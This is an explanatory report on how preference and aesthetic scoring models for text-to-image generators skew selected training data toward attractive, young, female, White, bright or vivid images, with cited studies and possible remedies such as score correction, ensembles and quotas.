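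The clearest example of such a shift reaching the generator comes from a safety filter. In 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, generators trained on the filtered data sometimes made more images of men and fewer of women than those trained on the original data. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that the word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that OpenAI reduced this bias in the next version by making its filters less selective.

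Most studies of preference models examine only part of this chain. Some compare scores without training a generator. Others optimise images directly against the score, which can push them much further towards high scores than selection does.

### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first tested whether attractiveness affects how people judge image quality. They analysed answers from 47 people, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was, from 0 to 100.

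The main analysis compares only the two real faces in each set, since neither has faults from a generator. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. They did this both when ranking by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) and when ranking by "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006), but the effect was stronger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). There was weaker evidence that more trustworthy faces also ranked higher, and familiarity made no significant difference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

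Mannering and colleagues also used the rankings to simulate arena contests. Generated faces with an average attractiveness of 68 led real faces with an average of 34 by 124 points, enough to win about two thirds of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, averaging 64 against 54, they led by only 12 points. The researchers chose these match-ups deliberately, so the results show that attractiveness could distort an arena's rankings, but not how much it affects current ones.

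Mannering and colleagues next tested the preference models. They used an editing network to change 40 attributes in 100 CelebA-HQ photographs, one at a time and each at four random strengths, which produced 16,000 images. They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score.

| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness | Strongest other attribute |
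|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for every preference model except ImageReward, where it ranked fourth. It was not among the five strongest for CLIP or LAION's aesthetic predictor. Mannering and colleagues use both as controls that weren't trained on human preferences. But LAION's predictor was trained on human ratings, mostly of photographs, so such training doesn't always produce this bias.

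Editing one attribute can change others, so Mannering and colleagues also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five preference models trained partly on real images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two collections. Detailed captions written by a language model generally weakened the bias in the edited images, but eliminated it only for ImageReward.

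These results apply to selection whenever the candidates for a prompt differ in attractiveness. However, the tests with generators used direct optimisation instead of selection. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with gradients from HPS v2.1 made faces more attractive according to an automatic predictor, and so did fine-tuning a face generator with gradients from PickScore. The faces also became younger and more female.

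Mannering and colleagues also tried ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise an image's score. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", ReNO raised the average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's images from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the HPS v2.1 score is also supposed to measure how well an image matches its prompt.

Selection would have a much smaller effect than ReNO, which raised the HPS v2.1 score by about seven standard deviations of the original images' scores. Keeping the best of eight images raises it by 1.42. If attractiveness rises in proportion to the score, selection would raise attractiveness from 0.15 to about 0.29. The same calculation for another generator, SDXL-Turbo, gives an increase from 0.49 to 0.63. By these rough estimates, the shift would be noticeable after one round.

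### Sexualisation, gender and race

Much of the evidence on other biases also comes from experiments with ReNO. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three fast generators, using prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones. Training a generator on the unfiltered Pick-a-Pic pairs, from which PickScore learned, also made the generator produce more harmful images.

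Abdel Magid and colleagues tested for changes in race and gender by optimising images of people in particular groups for neutral prompts, such as one for a doctor at work. A classifier labelled 89% of the initially non-White subjects as White after optimisation with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Optimising for ImageReward also changed the label from female to male in more than 39% of the images of women. The classifier compares CLIP vectors, so some of these changes may be classification errors.

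The direction of the gender shift depends on the prompt and the preference model, so developers have to test the combination they plan to use. When Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 portraits for HPS v2.1, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of matched images in which the main difference was the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest on average, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, men tended to score higher in mostly male jobs and women in mostly female jobs. However, men scored higher in many mostly female jobs, but not the reverse.

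These comparisons are more relevant to selection than the ReNO tests, because a filter uses only the scores. If the eight candidate images of a doctor include men and women, such differences can decide which image enters the training set. But Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't select a dataset or train a generator on one. A consistent difference in rank can come from a very small difference in score, which would rarely decide between images that differ in many other ways. Some of the matched images also differed in details such as earrings or background.

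### Brightness, composition and colour

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did use scores to select training data, for inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of an image. For each prompt, a generator made 16 versions, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair for DPO. Yuan and colleagues repeated this with nine scoring models and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of the results, where higher numbers mean brighter light, more complex composition and more vivid colours. The "average rank" rows are for an ensemble of all nine scoring models.

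| Generator | Pairs selected by | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPS v2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Average rank | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPS v2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Average rank | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The choice of preference model clearly affected BrushNet's results, but it changed FLUX.1 Fill's by only about one point or less. Part of BrushNet's difference may come from the strength of training, because Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times as high for HPS v2 as for PickScore in their tuned runs. The table has no row for the original generators.

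The same bias can help one generator and harm another. BrushNet already makes vivid images, and training with the preference model HPS v2 made them unnaturally bright and crowded. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer images, and training with HPS v2 improved them.

Yuan and colleagues traced the bias to the human choices behind each model. They had GPT-4 rate 1,000 image pairs from each collection. In HPD v2, the preferred images scored 1.4 points higher for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, the differences were between −0.2 and 0.2. This helps explain why HPS v2 rewards vivid images, but it doesn't explain why PickScore favours muted ones, since a model trained on choices with almost no difference would be expected to be neutral.

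### The LAION filter

*The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes the developers of the Krea image generator, who found that LAION's aesthetic predictor also strongly favours bright images, along with women, blurry backgrounds and soft textures. They consider aesthetic scores useful for removing bad images, but warn that using them to choose high-quality data adds hidden biases.

Taylor and colleagues compared captions in the LAION set that has a cut-off of 4.5 with the captions of images that score at least 6.5. Captions that mention women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more common in the high-scoring set than chance would predict, while those that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common. The high-scoring set has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian" and 9 with "transgender".

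Their measure was pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of a word's share of the captions after selection to its share before. A value of 0 means no change. The words for "white" and "Latino" both had −0.95, so they were at most about half as common after selection. The result for "white" is hard to interpret because the word often describes the colour of an object. Captions also include only what someone chose to mention, so they are an incomplete record of who appears in the images.

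Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman art, or from the department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. These departments contain many three-dimensional objects, which the predictor generally scores low, so the test can't fully separate a bias against objects from a bias against particular cultures.

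The raters were a narrow group, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for the AI-generated part of the predictor's training data. The audit is direct evidence of how a learned score changes a dataset, but Taylor and colleagues didn't train a generator on the resulting data.

### Images that are meant to be ugly or disturbing

A user may ask for a blurred photograph, clashing colours or a frightened face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether preference models score images higher for following such requests. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or distorted shapes. Each test pair had one image generated from the original caption and one from the altered caption. The preference model scored both images against the altered caption, and was correct if it gave the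 higher score to the image that fitted that caption better. A vision-language model that agreed well with human judges determined which image fitted better.

A separate test used happy scenes edited to show anger, fear or sadness. It measured whether the model chose the edited image when the prompt asked for that emotion. BLIP, in the first row of the table, measures only how well an image matches its text.

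| Model | Altered captions | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

A model that avoids one of these biases can still have another. PickScore reached 85.1% on the altered captions, but its correlation with facial attractiveness is among the highest.

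HPSv3 did worse than guessing in all four tests. It probably didn't fail because it misunderstood the prompts, since the much smaller BLIP did well. Guo and colleagues point to how HPSv3's developers collected its data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and keeping only pairs with very high agreement also removed unusual tastes.

The bias extends to real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as motion blur or grain, and generated a clean image of each subject. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. HPSv3 gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.86, lower than the average for images from most modern generators.

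These tests measure scoring, so their results apply quite directly to filtering. If only some of eight candidates show the requested blur or anger, HPSv3 will often select one that doesn't. The evidence for generators comes from reinforcement learning. A version of FLUX optimised for HPS v2.1 and CLIP scored 0.27 for showing anger on request, while FLUX.1-dev scored 0.51. For happiness, the optimised version scored higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.50. A developer who needs blurred or angry images could select them with a text-matching score instead of a preference score.

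### Changing the instructions or correcting the score

The simplest remedy is to ask raters about fidelity instead of taste. In Mannering and colleagues' study, this reduced the effect of attractiveness but didn't remove it. ImageReward's low correlation also suggests that this helps, because its instructions put little weight on taste. But its raters gave separate scores first, which may also have made them look more carefully. A better test would be to train two preference models on the same images with different instructions, which none of these studies did.

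A developer can also correct the scores of an existing model. Mannering and colleagues add a multiple of the predicted attractiveness $A$ to each score $S$, which gives the adjusted score

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1.$$

They choose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise $\lVert S - \hat S \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat S)$. The first term keeps the adjusted scores $\hat S$ close to the original scores $S$. The second penalises mutual information between attractiveness $A$ and the adjusted scores, which is zero when the two are independent.

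Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. By the earlier formula, choosing the best of eight images would then shift attractiveness by 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.47. Across four preference models and five generators, no correlation was above 0.11 after the correction. However, they didn't train a generator with the corrected scores. The correction also depends on an automatic attractiveness predictor, which has its own biases, and it shouldn't apply to prompts that ask for an attractive face.

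### Averaging several models or writing explicit rules

The ensemble that Yuan and colleagues tested ranks the 16 candidates separately under each of nine scoring models, then averages the ranks. Using ranks prevents a model with a wide range of scores from dominating the average. On one benchmark, BrushNet trained on the ensemble's pairs received a GPT-4 rating of 82.2, compared with 82.7 for PickScore's pairs, 79.9 for HPS v2's and 79.2 for random pairs. For FLUX.1 Fill, the ratings were 84.6, 84.2, 84.7 and 83.5, in the same order. The ensemble came within 0.5 points of the best rating in both cases, which is useful when a developer doesn't know which preference model suits a generator.

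Averaging the models' scores reduces bias most when their biases point in opposite directions, as those of HPS v2 and PickScore do for brightness. It can't remove a bias that all the models share, such as the one towards attractive faces, and may strengthen it. If five scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with attractiveness and 0.6 with each other, their average has a correlation of 0.61 with attractiveness, because the models' separate errors partly cancel while the shared bias remains. When Yuan and colleagues saw shared biases grow in a later version of their ensemble, they gave more weight to two models trained only to match images with text.

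Explicit rules make it easier to see what a score rewards. In an example from Kao and colleagues, a generator optimised for HPSv3 added a person to a picture of a chef's hat behind a snowball. The image had a high HPSv3 score, although the prompt didn't mention a person. The version optimised for Kao and colleagues' learned rules showed only the requested objects. In a test with 30 people and 20 prompts, participants chose the rule-based version's image from four options 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Kao and colleagues report a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is too small for a test with only 20 prompts.

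This evidence comes from reinforcement learning, and Kao and colleagues did not test for demographic bias. Rules learned from human choices can also repeat the raters' biases, but a developer can at least check the list of rules for them.

### Comparing the data before and after selection

None of these remedies guarantees a balanced training set, so counting what each stage of selection keeps is useful. This table uses invented numbers for a developer who makes eight images for each of 10,000 prompts, keeps the best one for each prompt, and then drops those below a cut-off.

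| Main subject | All candidates | Best of eight | Above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 16,000 (20%) | 2,400 (24%) | 1,800 (30%) |
| Older women | 4,000 (5%) | 400 (4%) | 120 (2%) |
| Men | 20,000 (25%) | 2,300 (23%) | 1,200 (20%) |
| No people | 40,000 (50%) | 4,900 (49%) | 2,880 (48%) |
| Total | 80,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |

If selection had kept the original shares, the final set would have about 300 images of older women, give or take 33 by chance, but it has only 120. Most of the loss happens at the cut-off, which removes 70% of the remaining images of older women but only 25% of those of younger women. A developer who compared only the first and last columns would not know which rule to change.

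The next step is to find out whether the rejected images are worse. People can rate a sample for visual faults without seeing the scores. If images of older women score lower than equally rated images of younger women, the preference model is biased. If the images of older women have more faults, the lower scores are justified, and the developer could generate more candidates for those prompts.

A quota fixes each group's share in advance. To restore the original shares in a set of 6,000, the developer would take the 300 highest-scoring of the 400 images of older women and 1,200 of the 2,400 images of younger women. Of those 300 images, 180 would be from below the cut-off. Weighting avoids accepting these by counting each of the 120 accepted images of older women 2.5 times and each accepted image of a younger woman about 0.67 times, but the generator may then overfit to those 120.

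OpenAI used weighting to correct the effect of its safety filter on DALL·E 2. According to The Decoder, the filter had changed the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%, and weighting reduced both changes to about 1% in either direction. In the experiments on repeated selection, adding real images of the classes that were disappearing also worked better than adding a larger, evenly spread set.

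A quota protects only the groups that the developer counts, so within the 300 images of older women, the score can still favour the most attractive faces or the brightest light. The developer should compare those features too. The original shares may also be a poor target, because generators often produce little variety when a prompt doesn't specify who should appear. Automatic labels for age, gender and race contain errors, so people should check a sample from each group. Requested styles and emotions are easier to count, because the developer can take them from the prompts and check whether the selected images show them.
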